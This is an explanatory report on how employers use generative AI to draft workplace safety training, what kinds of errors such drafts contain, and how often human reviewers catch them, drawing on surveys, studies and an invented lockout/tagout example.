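# Human review of AI-drafted workplace training: real checking and rubber-stamp approval

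## What separates a real review from a signature?

Workplace training is what an employer teaches staff so that they can do their jobs safely and within the law. It includes induction courses, machine procedures, quizzes, videos and the short safety talks that supervisors give at the start of a shift. People wrote all of it until a few years ago, but many employers now use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT or Copilot that produces text, images or speech on request) to write the first version, which a person checks before workers see it. An "AI draft" is any training material that starts this way.

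Human review is important because generative AI writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, and a worker who is new to a machine can't tell the difference. But "a person checked it" can mean that someone spent an afternoon comparing the draft with the machine's manual or just clicked "approve", and the file has the same name and date in either case.

### From prompt to published course

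A course usually begins with a request, say from a plant manager who needs a module on a new machine. A course designer in the learning and development department (L&D) collects the source documents: the manual, the company's own procedure, the regulation, perhaps notes from a talk with an experienced mechanic. The designer then writes a prompt, the instructions that tell the AI system what to produce, for whom and from which documents. Some tools search those documents for relevant passages and pass them to the AI along with the prompt. Norman and Lacy (2025), in *Policy Considerations for Mitigating Risks Associated with Developing Training Using Generative AI*, recommend this for military courses, but warn that it does not by itself rule out invented content. (Both work for a company that makes a course-drafting tool, and their paper offers recommendations, not test results.)

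The draft comes back in seconds or minutes. Norman and Lacy want people to review it in layers. The designer checks the order of the material, its level and its fit with the learning objectives. Then a subject-matter expert, who knows the job, hazard or law in question, checks the content, and a second expert may check it again where safety is critical. In many companies a lawyer or safety manager also signs. Finally, the designer publishes the course in a learning management system, the software that delivers courses to workers and records who has finished them.

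From then on, every worker on the list gets the same text, errors included, and the system files a completion record for each one. Tobin (2026) points out in *The New Training Gap Safety Leaders Aren't Watching* that neither a completion record nor a quiz score proves that a worker can do the task safely.

Some courses skip most of this route. Tilo (2026), in *L&D leaders shift focus to skills erosion amid AI adoption*, reports on a RedThread Research study in which a global head of learning found that leaders across her company were already building their own courses with AI. A manager who does that can end up as the course's designer, expert and approver.

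### How many training departments draft with AI

Most training departments probably use AI, though the exact share is uncertain because many of the numbers come from companies that sell training software. One exception is *Organizational Use of AI for Talent Development* (2025), from the Association for Talent Development (ATD), a professional body for trainers. In that report, 70% of respondents said their training department used AI, and 89% of those organisations used generative AI, or about 62% of the total. Taylor and Vinauskaitė (2025) reported a lower figure in *AI in L&D*, with 54% using AI, up from 40% the year before. The most common use was creating learning content. Their 606 respondents volunteered, and three companies in the training business sponsored the report.

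Vendors' surveys report higher figures. LearnUpon's *The 2026 AI in L&D report* (2026) puts AI use at 89% of L&D teams, based on a survey of 1,320 professionals in the United States and Britain. Synthesia's *AI in Learning & Development Report 2026* (2026) reports 87%, but that includes teams running pilots, and Synthesia says its 421 respondents probably overrepresent early adopters.

"Using AI" also covers more than drafting courses with it. Synthesia found 60% using it for content and quizzes. Thinkific (2026), which sells a platform for online courses, reports that 67% of professionals use AI in learning programmes and 44% generate educational content with it. In a survey by the course provider Go1, covered by Learning News, 82% of organisations used AI in learning, but more than half said that less than 30% of their content was "AI-powered". So most employers seem to use AI for some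 of their training, but a typical one seems to use it for well under half of its material.

That share will probably grow. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 223 heads of L&D in April and May 2026, and 84% expected AI use in content development to become more common over the next year. Cost is part of the attraction. Learning News reports that Vinauskaitė and Taylor, after interviews at around 20 organisations, concluded that AI tools now produce content quickly, cheaply and at "good enough" quality.

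There is much less evidence on safety training in particular. The Institute for Work & Health's *Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety* (2025) found that about a quarter of 810 Canadian safety professionals worked for organisations that used AI for health and safety. But the survey took place in the summer of 2024, and respondents reported uses such as hazard detection and camera monitoring, not drafting courses.

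### Why checking is now the slow step

ATD's *The New L&D Bottleneck* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that trainers are now held up by checking rather than production. AI shortens drafting from weeks to minutes, but experts read no faster and the company has no more of them. If a department produces five times as many modules, a mechanic who used to receive one a month to check now receives five, and still has machines to repair. Norman and Lacy likewise expect experts' time to run short when production speeds up. Farmer (2026), in *The AI fire hydrant*, argues that faster creation will only put pressure on teams already at capacity unless organisations also change how they judge the work.

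These arguments are not based on measurements. LearnUpon's survey adds a little evidence, though only 23% of respondents said they now spend more time writing, rewriting and double-checking generic AI drafts, and LearnUpon sells an alternative to generic tools. In the same survey, 86% called human review non-negotiable, but only 26% had a consistent process for it. For companies with a backlog of drafts awaiting final review, LearnUpon recommends building guardrails into the software "so approvals happen automatically", which would clear the backlog by removing the human reviewer.

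### An invented example: the packaging line

Suppose an American factory needs a training module on lockout/tagout for its packaging line. (The factory, the module and all their numbers are invented.) Lockout/tagout means cutting off and locking a machine's energy sources before anyone works on it, with a tag on each lock showing who put it there. Workers must also release any stored energy, such as compressed air, because it can move a part after the power is off.

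An AI system drafts the module, and the draft makes 200 statements that somebody could check and find right or wrong. Nine of them are wrong. The draft also leaves out one step that it needs, which brings the total to ten errors. Four of them will be useful later:

- The draft names a British regulation as the one that binds the factory.
- It supports a claim about injuries with a citation to a report that does not exist.
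- It never tells the worker to release the air pressure left in the machine's cylinders after closing the supply valve.
- The answer key to the quiz marks the wrong option as correct. According to the key, a worker may start the repair as soon as the lock is on, when the right answer is to press the start button first and confirm that the machine is dead.

Unlike the other errors, the missing air-pressure step is not among the 200 statements, so a reviewer could check every line in the module and never find it. Tobin warns of this kind of gap in training that looks complete but lacks the site's own hazards and procedures or the rules of its jurisdiction.

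### The test: would a wrong draft have changed the decision?

When a factory's safety manager approves an AI-drafted training module, the review was meaningful if the manager would have corrected or rejected a faulty draft. If the manager would have signed the module whether it was sound or faulty, it was rubber-stamp approval, even if the draft happened to be fine.

Suppose the factory drafts ten modules and four contain a serious error. If a manager signs all ten, workers get four faulty modules, just as they would with no review. If the manager stops three of the faulty modules and approves the other seven, workers get only one. The signature is useful to people who rely on it only because the review lowers the chance that an approved module is faulty, in this case from 40% to about 14%.

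The test has some consequences that are easy to miss. Effort does not settle the matter: a reviewer who spends an hour on commas and slide colours alters the draft a good deal, but would have made the same alterations whatever the draft contained about air pressure. A manager who rejects every AI draft on principle fails as well, since that decision also takes no account of the content. And the result can vary with the kind of error. A lawyer may give the module a real review as far as the regulation goes and rubber-stamp everything about valves. (The law has tests of its own for "meaningful" human involvement.)

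### What a reviewer needs

To stop a faulty draft, a reviewer has to notice the error, be willing to report it and have the authority to reject the draft. Noticing the error takes knowledge of the subject, access to the sources and time. Willingness to report it depends on independence from the person who wants the draft published. A reviewer who lacks any one of these five things may approve a draft that should have failed.

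Knowledge matters most for catching the missing air-pressure step, because nothing in the text points to the omission. A course designer who has never opened a packaging machine will find the procedure clear and well organised, while a mechanic who has worked on the line will notice that the step is missing. Training magazine's *AI as Muse, Sparring Partner, or Ghostwriter in L&D and HR* similarly observes that polished AI output shows no obvious problems until someone with the relevant expertise reviews it. The article accepts a single pass for a trivia quiz but recommends expert review for compliance training.

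The mechanic's experience doesn't help with the invented citation, though. The title sounds plausible and nobody has read every report on machine injuries, so only a search for the document will expose it. ATD therefore insists that when a draft cites Section 4.2 of a manual, the designer physically opens the manual to that section. AI drafts are especially good at sounding right, and a reviewer who receives the slides without the source documents can judge only how the text sounds.

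A real review also needs enough time. A reviewer with half an hour to check 200 statements has nine seconds for each, which is not long enough to find the right page of a manual, let alone read it. The reviewer skims instead, and most of the errors get through unchecked. Norman and Lacy expect the risk of undetected errors to rise significantly when an organisation adopts AI to shorten its schedule and also cuts its experts' involvement to save time.

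A reviewer may also find an error and have a reason to keep quiet. For example, a production manager might order a module so that the line can start on Monday, and also be the person who approves it. Reporting a problem with the quiz would delay the start that the manager wants. The same conflict of interest can arise when managers build their own courses.

ATD's recommended workflow has a milder version of the problem. The designer who chose the sources and wrote the prompt also checks the facts and has the final say on the result. That designer has the sources, and perhaps the time, but is reviewing their own work. If the British regulation got into the draft because the designer put it in the source folder, checking the draft against that folder will make the mistake look correct.

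Finally, suppose the mechanic notices the missing step and reports it in a comment. The designer has a deadline, marks the comment "resolved" and publishes. The mechanic's review was careful and knowledgeable, but it had no effect because the mechanic had no power to withhold approval. Norman and Lacy recommend making the expert's approval a documented step, with a specified process for settling disagreements and software controls over who may approve content.

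### Counting what a review catches

A single signature doesn't show what the reviewer would have done with a different draft. But if someone knows how many errors a draft contains, they can measure the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of those errors the reviewer finds. For example, an expert who finds six of the ten errors in the lockout/tagout module has a catch rate of 60%.

The designer then fixes five of the six but leaves the invented citation in place because the narrator has already recorded that slide. Five errors remain in the module after approval. These escaped errors include the citation as well as the four errors the expert missed, so subtracting the catch rate from 100% would undercount them. Finding an error and removing it are separate steps, often done by different people.

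The expert also makes two false corrections, which are changes that make a correct statement wrong or flags that mark a correct statement as wrong. In the first, the expert rewrites a correct statement about the colour of the locks and makes it wrong. In the second, the expert flags a correct statement about who may remove a lock, but the designer looks it up and leaves it unchanged. The two false corrections affect only about 1% of the 191 correct statements, but the error about lock colour reaches the workers. The published module therefore has six errors, five from the AI system and one from the reviewer.

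None of these counts reflects how much an error matters. If the air-pressure step is among the four errors the expert missed, the mechanic who reaches into the machine is still in danger, despite the 60% catch rate. A reviewer who found only three errors, including that one, would have protected the mechanic better.

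## What errors do AI-drafted training materials contain, and what harm can they do?

The most direct official evidence on faulty AI drafts is a September 2026 advisory from WorkSafeNB, the workplace-safety regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, about problems it had observed in AI-generated safety documents. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026), some policies referred to the laws of other provinces, and some documents cited American standards. Others had inaccurate or incomplete content, left out the workplace's own hazards or required procedures, or raised privacy concerns. The advisory covers policies and procedures rather than courses, but courses usually teach the written procedures, so a fault in a procedure tends to end up in the course. The list doesn't show how common each fault is.

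For a reviewer, the important difference between these faults is how hard they are to spot. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which graded AI feedback on statistics exams, makes a similar distinction. Some mistakes only annoy students, who can tell at once that the feedback is wrong. Other explanations were wrong but convincingly worded, and these "silently" put incorrect ideas into students' minds.

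### Errors that a reviewer can look up

Wrong facts and invented citations are the easiest errors to confirm, because a reviewer can check the source, but they can go unnoticed because the text around them is often right. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a chatbot that advises hospital staff on preventing accidents. Its developers asked it seven test questions, including what to do about staff who fail to report a patient's pacemaker. The chatbot sensibly suggested standard intake forms, checklists and alerts in the patient's record. But in this very small test, all seven answers contained invented material, most often references to guideline sections that were wrong or too specific. A reviewer who knows the subject would agree with the advice and might see no reason to look up the section numbers.

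AI models invent things partly because many of them guess when they don't have an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures leave out every question the model got right, so they are not error rates for a whole draft. Still, the choice of model could make a large difference to how many gaps in a draft are filled with inventions rather than marked "not known".

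Rules from the wrong place are harder to spot than invented ones, because they are real. The British regulation in the packaging-line module exists and says roughly what the draft claims, so a quick search would seem to confirm it. An American safety manager would probably notice the word "British", but many mix-ups are subtler. Michigan Tech's *Proceed with Caution* (2026), a set of slides from a university safety event, warns that AI drafts apply the rules of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, in states such as California that set stricter ones. (The slides also mention a 15% error rate for general-purpose models, but give no source for it.)

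AI drafts can also rely on old versions of a rule. WSPS's *Can ChatGPT help your workplace build health and safety policies?* describes an example from the early days of ChatGPT. A consultant at WSPS, a safety organisation in Ontario, asked what British Columbia's regulation required on heat stress. ChatGPT answered that only a general duty of care applied. The province had changed its regulation and had one of Canada's strictest hot-weather programmes, but the free version of ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021. When the consultant asked about guards for a pedestal grinder, the answer relied on American information.

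Many current tools can search the web, so a model's training cut-off date matters less than it did. But a tool that works from a company's own folder will still repeat a 2019 procedure if that is the version in the folder.

### Errors that no source will reveal

Reviewers won't find other faults even by carefully comparing the text with its sources, because every sentence is true. Generic text seems to be the most common such fault. A line such as "wear appropriate protective equipment" can't be wrong, but it doesn't tell a worker which gloves to wear.

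In *LM-DSB*, Zhao, Mehta and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to write daily safety bulletins for construction sites from 37 company safety documents. One bulletin covered work in trenches and confined spaces at −25°C in Edmonton. Two consecutive sections gave workers nearly identical instructions to make sure that equipment worked, wear appropriate protective equipment and follow established procedures. The bulletin didn't specify which procedures. Another, on hazardous energy and compressed gas, gave vague timings where workers needed specific intervals.

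A model that lacks a site's details may also make them up. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) tested AI-written software for construction safety and found that the software used invented values more often when requests left out details, as frontline communication typically does. The instructions told the models to fill in missing values, so they were partly responsible for the errors. A plant manager who asks for a complete training module but forgets to mention the air pressure is making a similar request.

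Missing-content errors are hazards, exceptions or necessary steps that the draft leaves out, and they are probably the most dangerous kind. The trench bulletin left out carbon monoxide, which can build up in the confined space from the exhaust of a diesel heater if workers bring one in during very cold weather. The system had documents about trenches, cold weather and diesel heating but did not connect them. Zhao and colleagues blame the small size of their model, which runs on an office computer. A larger model may well do better.

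Other research also suggests that AI models can reason badly even when they have the relevant facts. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) found that every model it tested could reliably compare a single reading with its safety limit, but the models consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings were elevated at once. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which more than 64% of the errors came from faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. If that holds for training drafts, giving the AI system more documents will remove only some of the errors.

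Medical studies show that AI answers can score well for accuracy and still leave out important safety information. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested chatbots on questions about shingles. Every chatbot had the same median accuracy score, 4.00, but the researchers classed 66 of the 230 answers (29%) as potentially unsafe. The main problems included too little advice on when to seek urgent help and incomplete warnings about medicines. The major errors in *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* were also omissions of critical safety information. This problem doesn't seem specific to medicine, since a lockout/tagout procedure depends just as much on its exceptions and warnings.

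WSPS's consultant also asked ChatGPT what Ontario employers have to post on the wall. The answer left out several items, including the employer's own health and safety policy, and got one word wrong, saying that employers "should" post information about the safety committee where the law says "must".

### Quiz keys and pictures

Reviewers can easily miss errors in a quiz key because they tend to read only the questions. The statistics-exam study describes feedback that marked a student wrong for entering €0.30 instead of 30 cents. Most students would notice that the feedback was wrong, but a new worker who picks the safe answer in the packaging-line quiz loses the mark and has little reason to doubt the key.

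It is less clear how often AI-written quizzes contain such errors. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model*, a study of medical students' record-keeping, cites two groups of researchers who found more factual errors in AI-written test questions and called for rigorous expert review.

Pictures and videos can contradict correct text. For example, an AI-generated image for the packaging-line module might show a padlock on the machine's start button, when the lock belongs on the switch that cuts the power. The caption is right, so a reviewer who reads only the script would miss the error. Many workers will remember the picture better than the caption, especially if they are reading in their second language.

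### How often experts find errors

Published error rates for AI-written teaching and safety material run from about 0.1% to 100%, mainly because researchers count different things. The lowest figure comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in British classrooms where human tutors checked messages drafted by LearnLM, an AI tutoring model. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts and found no harmful content. One of the five misstated a number in an exercise on highest common factors. These were short messages about school mathematics, which is the same in every school, whereas workplace training may have to cover equipment specific to one site, such as the valves on a packaging line. The count also includes only the errors that the tutors noticed.

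All seven of the radiotherapy chatbot's answers were partly wrong, but the answers were long, and one invented detail was enough for an answer to be counted as wrong. In the pharmacology study, teaching staff had to change nearly half of the AI's feedback before students could see it.

A low error rate per message can still add up over a whole course. LearnLM's rate, about 0.14% of messages, was the lowest in any of these studies. If each of the 200 statements in a module had that same chance of error, and errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one error in the module would be about 24% (1 − (1 − 0.0014)²⁰⁰).

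Experts' ratings are more common than counts of errors, but they are less useful here because they measure how a document strikes an experienced reader, and AI systems are good at making a good impression. Zhao and colleagues asked 40 construction-management professionals to read three bulletins and score them from 1 to 5. The bulletins averaged 4.20 for compliance with regulations and 4.10 for factual accuracy. Their lowest average, 3.50, was for how clearly they told workers what to do. They averaged 3.98 for completeness, even though one of them had missed the carbon monoxide.

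Material written by people has errors too, and AI drafts aren't always worse. In *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, experts rated advice for office workers without knowing its source. A specialised chatbot working from selected documents got the best overall score. Standard educational materials did comparably well on accuracy and safety, but the experts found them much less useful and less complete. None of these studies graded a finished workplace course, though Zhao and colleagues' bulletins come closest to one.

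### What workers report

In September 2026, TRADESAFE polled 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. The company sells lockout/tagout devices and other safety equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that 36% of the workers had come across at least one AI-generated safety document that was out of date, too vague or missing a step they needed.

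Of the respondents, 20% had also seen a bad result that they connected with a faulty AI document. For 11% it was a near miss, for 7% a minor injury, for 6% an inspection that the employer failed, and for 5% damaged property or equipment. Serious injuries were the least common at 3%, which would be about 15 people if the figure refers to the whole sample.

These outcomes are self-reported and call for caution. A worker who sees a near miss can rarely know that an AI system wrote the procedure, let alone that its error caused the near miss. Only 31% of frontline workers said they could see how their employer produced safety documents. Among the 399 respondents with some view of the process, 51%, or about 203 people, said their organisation used generative AI to help write safety documents. If the 36% refers to all 514 respondents, about 185 people had seen a faulty AI document. So either almost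 everyone who knew of AI use at work had also seen a faulty document, or some respondents were guessing that AI was involved.

Answers about review differed widely by role. Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) states that 77% of safety professionals "do not report" independent review, a group that could include some who didn't know whether it happened. But safety professionals are the people most likely to do the reviewing, so if three-quarters of them can't confirm that it takes place, the leaders' confidence looks too high.

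### What happens to people who learn from wrong material

An error that gets past review can mislead workers only if they believe it, and experiments suggest that most learners do. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and a search engine. They could also report problems using a button under every answer and earn a small cash bonus for doing so.

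Despite all this help, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for participants whose chatbot made no errors.

Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works for experts, but beginners don't know enough to notice a conflict. Participants who knew less about the subject lost more from the errors, and those who weren't native English speakers were less likely to report them. Both groups are common among new hires in factories and on building sites. Participants were also invited to look for problems, which workers taking a compulsory course usually aren't. However, these findings about statistics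 may not apply to machine repair, where a worker who has handled similar machines may know when a step is missing.

People who repeatedly get wrong answers from an AI assistant don't seem to become more suspicious of it unless somebody tells them the right answers. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no such feedback found an assistant that had been wrong every time as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only in a back-and-forth conversation, and only if the person was already confident of the true answer. When people read fixed hints, false claims were as persuasive as true ones. A training module is mostly fixed text for people who don't yet know the answer, so it matches the conditions in which participants did worst.

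Learners' reports won't reveal these errors either. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), students used an AI assistant while watching lecture videos. Most said they had noticed no mistakes, and none pointed one out to the assistant. Two experts then reviewed the assistant's answers and found some mistakes, though most were off-topic answers rather than false ones.

Some experiments found less harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. Three groups got feedback on twelve maths problems that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and the fourth got no feedback. The learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those with no feedback. They also spent more time on the problems and were more confused, and Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors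 and so thought harder. The learners whose feedback was wrong half the time made no significant gain.

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, found that people learned more from wrong explanations than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations.

These results probably don't carry over well to safety training. A learner can redo a sum and find that the explanation is wrong, and an explanation with an arithmetic error may still teach the method. A worker who was never taught to release the air pressure can discover the gap only when the machine moves. Errors are also much rarer in a real module. In the packaging-line example, nine of 200 statements are wrong, so most of what workers read is correct, which gives them a reason to trust the rest.

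Changing how the material is written may help a little. In a later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers made it easier for learners to spot faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty misled fewer people, but had mixed effects on how much learners learned.

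### How a gap in training leads to an accident

Experiments of this kind measure only test scores, but accident investigations can trace the effects of training through to harm at work. One of the best known is the US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), on the 2005 disaster at BP's Texas City refinery. The disaster happened long before generative AI, but it shows the harm that missing training can do.

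Operators were restarting a tall tower that separates flammable liquids. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in without letting any out. The tower overfilled, but a faulty gauge showed the level falling and an alarm failed to sound. Liquid escaped through a stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The Board found that operators' training had not adequately covered the hazards of start-up, including the danger of overfilling a tower. BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising unusual situations. The written start-up procedures were out of date, and operators had come to believe they could depart from them.

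The gap in training did no visible damage until the gauge failed and the operators needed information they couldn't get from it. Someone who has learned to compare the liquid going into a tower with the liquid coming out has a reason to distrust a falling reading. Similarly, a mechanic whose training left out the air-pressure step could skip it for months without harm, as long as the cylinders happened to be empty.

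Training was one of many causes in Texas City. The Board also blamed cost-cutting, tired operators, neglected equipment and temporary offices placed close to the unit, where the people who died were working. Serious accidents typically have many causes, so it is hard to say how many injuries better training would have prevented.

### Why one wrong module spreads further than one wrong trainer

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before AI drafting a factory had four trainers, each teaching 100 of its 400 workers. If one trainer forgot the air-pressure step, 100 workers would miss it and 300 would know it. If the factory then paired workers at random, the chance that neither member of a pair knew the step would be about a quarter of a quarter, or 6%. In the other pairs, at least one person would know to bleed the air first and could say so.

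If all 400 workers take the same faulty module, everyone on a shift will have learned the same error, so nobody can correct a colleague. E-learning courses written by people have this problem too. AI drafting adds to it by giving the same few reviewers more courses to check and by making the courses easy to reuse. A supervisor can paste the module into a chatbot and ask for a safety talk, which will leave out the same step as the module.

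In a classroom, trainees can also expose errors. An experienced mechanic may object, or a new worker may ask what the hissing noise is. The Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety (CCOHS, 2023) makes this point by imagining a landscaper who gives new staff guidelines from ChatGPT instead of proper training, and asking what happens if those workers have questions.

One advantage of a module over a trainer is that the designer can correct it once for everyone who takes it later. But the employer first has to learn of the error, and workers who have already finished the module won't see the correction unless the employer calls them back.

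The completion record makes this less likely. In the packaging-line example, the learning management system shows that 400 workers finished the module and passed the quiz. But the quiz came from the same draft, so it has no question about air pressure. The faulty key makes the record misleading even about what the quiz does cover, because a mechanic who knows to test the start button is marked wrong and may have to choose the dangerous answer to pass. A manager looking at the results would think the workforce was well trained, unless they noticed that the most experienced mechanics kept failing the same question.

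As of early December 2026, no official investigation appears to have traced an injury to AI-drafted training. WorkSafeNB's advisory describes faulty documents rather than accidents. The US Food and Drug Administration's letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a case linked to *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* (Tobin, 2026), concerns a manufacturer's compliance with the rules. The minor and serious injuries in the TRADESAFE survey are self-reported, and no published investigation appears to have examined them.

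This is less reassuring than it sounds. AI drafting has been common for only a few years, and accident investigations can take years to finish. The Chemical Safety Board took two years to report on Texas City. An investigator who asks for a dead worker's training file will usually get a course title, a date and a score. To find out whether AI-drafted training contributed to the accident, the investigator would also have to ask who wrote the course, and the employer would need to have kept the draft.

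## How many of the errors in AI drafts do reviewers catch?

In studies that measured error detection, reviewers caught between a quarter and about nine-tenths of the errors, depending largely on the kind of error and whether they had a reliable source to compare the text with. Almost all of this evidence comes from medicine, schools and data checking, so the numbers are only a rough guide to workplace training.

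Researchers usually measure catch rates with seeded errors, which are mistakes they put into the material on purpose. Some instead compare the reviewed text with a trustworthy original, such as a recording.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

The experiment most like the review of a training draft is by Biro and colleagues (2025), because the reviewers were qualified professionals reading fluent AI text in their own field. Many American patients send questions to their doctor through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft the answers. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies in a simulation. Four of the replies contained serious errors:

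- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccines.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 doctors caught about 33% of the faulty replies on average. At least 13 of them missed each error, including a misspelt medicine that was visible in the reply itself. Only five flagged the reply about the child. One doctor dealt with all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

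Some doctors edited a faulty reply without correcting the error. Medical Economics reports that seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 13 doctors missed each error, at least four must have edited the reply and left the error in. An expert reviewing a training module can also make many edits and still miss an error.

The doctors didn't seem to notice how badly the review had gone. Afterwards 90% of them said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

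The experiment was small, with only 20 doctors from one region and four errors to catch. Doctors might also take more care with a real patient, or less when they are busy. Since all 20 worked from AI drafts, the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked with the drafts removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced one left it in. But when the six doctors wrote notes on the same cases by hand, 58% of the time they also left out the items the AI had omitted. The researchers took this as a sign that the items weren't very important. It also suggests that some of the errors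 reviewers miss would have been there without AI.

### Checking figures against a table

Biro's experiment had too few errors to show which kinds are hardest for reviewers to catch. The much larger experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for that. The researchers paid 2,784 people, recruited online, to check figures from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, participants saw a table from a report and a statement such as "the 2020 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves, but they copied the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task.

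Everyone did a short tutorial and then checked ten tables. The researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors in which the figure was real but came from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot, such as a figure that didn't cover the whole company when the rules said it must. A summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen, so participants had the information but often couldn't apply it.

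The packaging-line module has an error resembling each of the last two kinds. The British regulation is a real rule from the wrong country, and a reviewer who compares it with the right source has a good chance of noticing. The error in the quiz key is more like a rule error. The wrong answer uses all the correct terms, and only someone who understands why a mechanic tests a machine after locking it will see that the answer is dangerous.

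Participants also made false corrections because they lacked knowledge. One company's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing that there are two accepted ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly. A course designer who reviews a lockout procedure without knowing the machine could similarly "fix" an instruction that looks odd but is right.

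Beck and colleagues also varied the task in three ways, one of which was to make some participants type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also made fewer false corrections. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who the participants were and how long they took. These results are less alarming than the abstracts of the paper and its journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), which both emphasize the harm.

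Whether the extra work did harm therefore depends on which mistake is worse. If a safety manager queries a correct statement about lock colours, the designer spends ten minutes looking it up, but a mechanic may lose a hand if the manager lets through a wrong statement about stored energy. For training where errors can injure people or put the employer in breach of the law, the abstract's emphasis is probably right, even though overall accuracy was no worse.

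The other two changes made little difference. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't improve accuracy, though the sum was small and most people had no chance of winning it. Participants whose first three AI figures were all wrong were no better at catching later errors than those whose first three were all right.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors than those who liked them. The sceptics also made more false corrections but were still more accurate overall.

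The participants weren't experts in emissions accounting, and Beck and colleagues warn that experts may behave differently. The study also had no group that read the tables without an AI suggestion. The task was easier than reviewing a course in one respect, because participants only had to judge whether one figure per screen was right, with the source beside it. A reviewer of a 200-statement module has to decide which statements to question and then find their sources.

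### Teachers checking a mark

If reviewers make the same mistakes when they check a colleague's work, the problem may have little to do with AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. The teachers corrected a wrong mark less when they believed an AI had given it, but only if the mark was too low.

Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI system. This mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the fair mark.

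When the original mark was too low, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The raw difference is about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, the figure news reports usually give. When the original mark was too high, the average gaps were 1.93 points if teachers thought it was a colleague's and 1.81 if they thought it was an AI's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

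The size of these gaps may matter more than the effect of the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points out. Even with a list of right and wrong answers, teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too low, and little more than a third when it was too high. This was true even when they thought a colleague had made the error. Some of the remaining gap may reflect judgement, since a teacher can have reasons to give a 7 instead of an 8. But much of it seems to come from starting with an existing answer, whether a person or an AI produced it.

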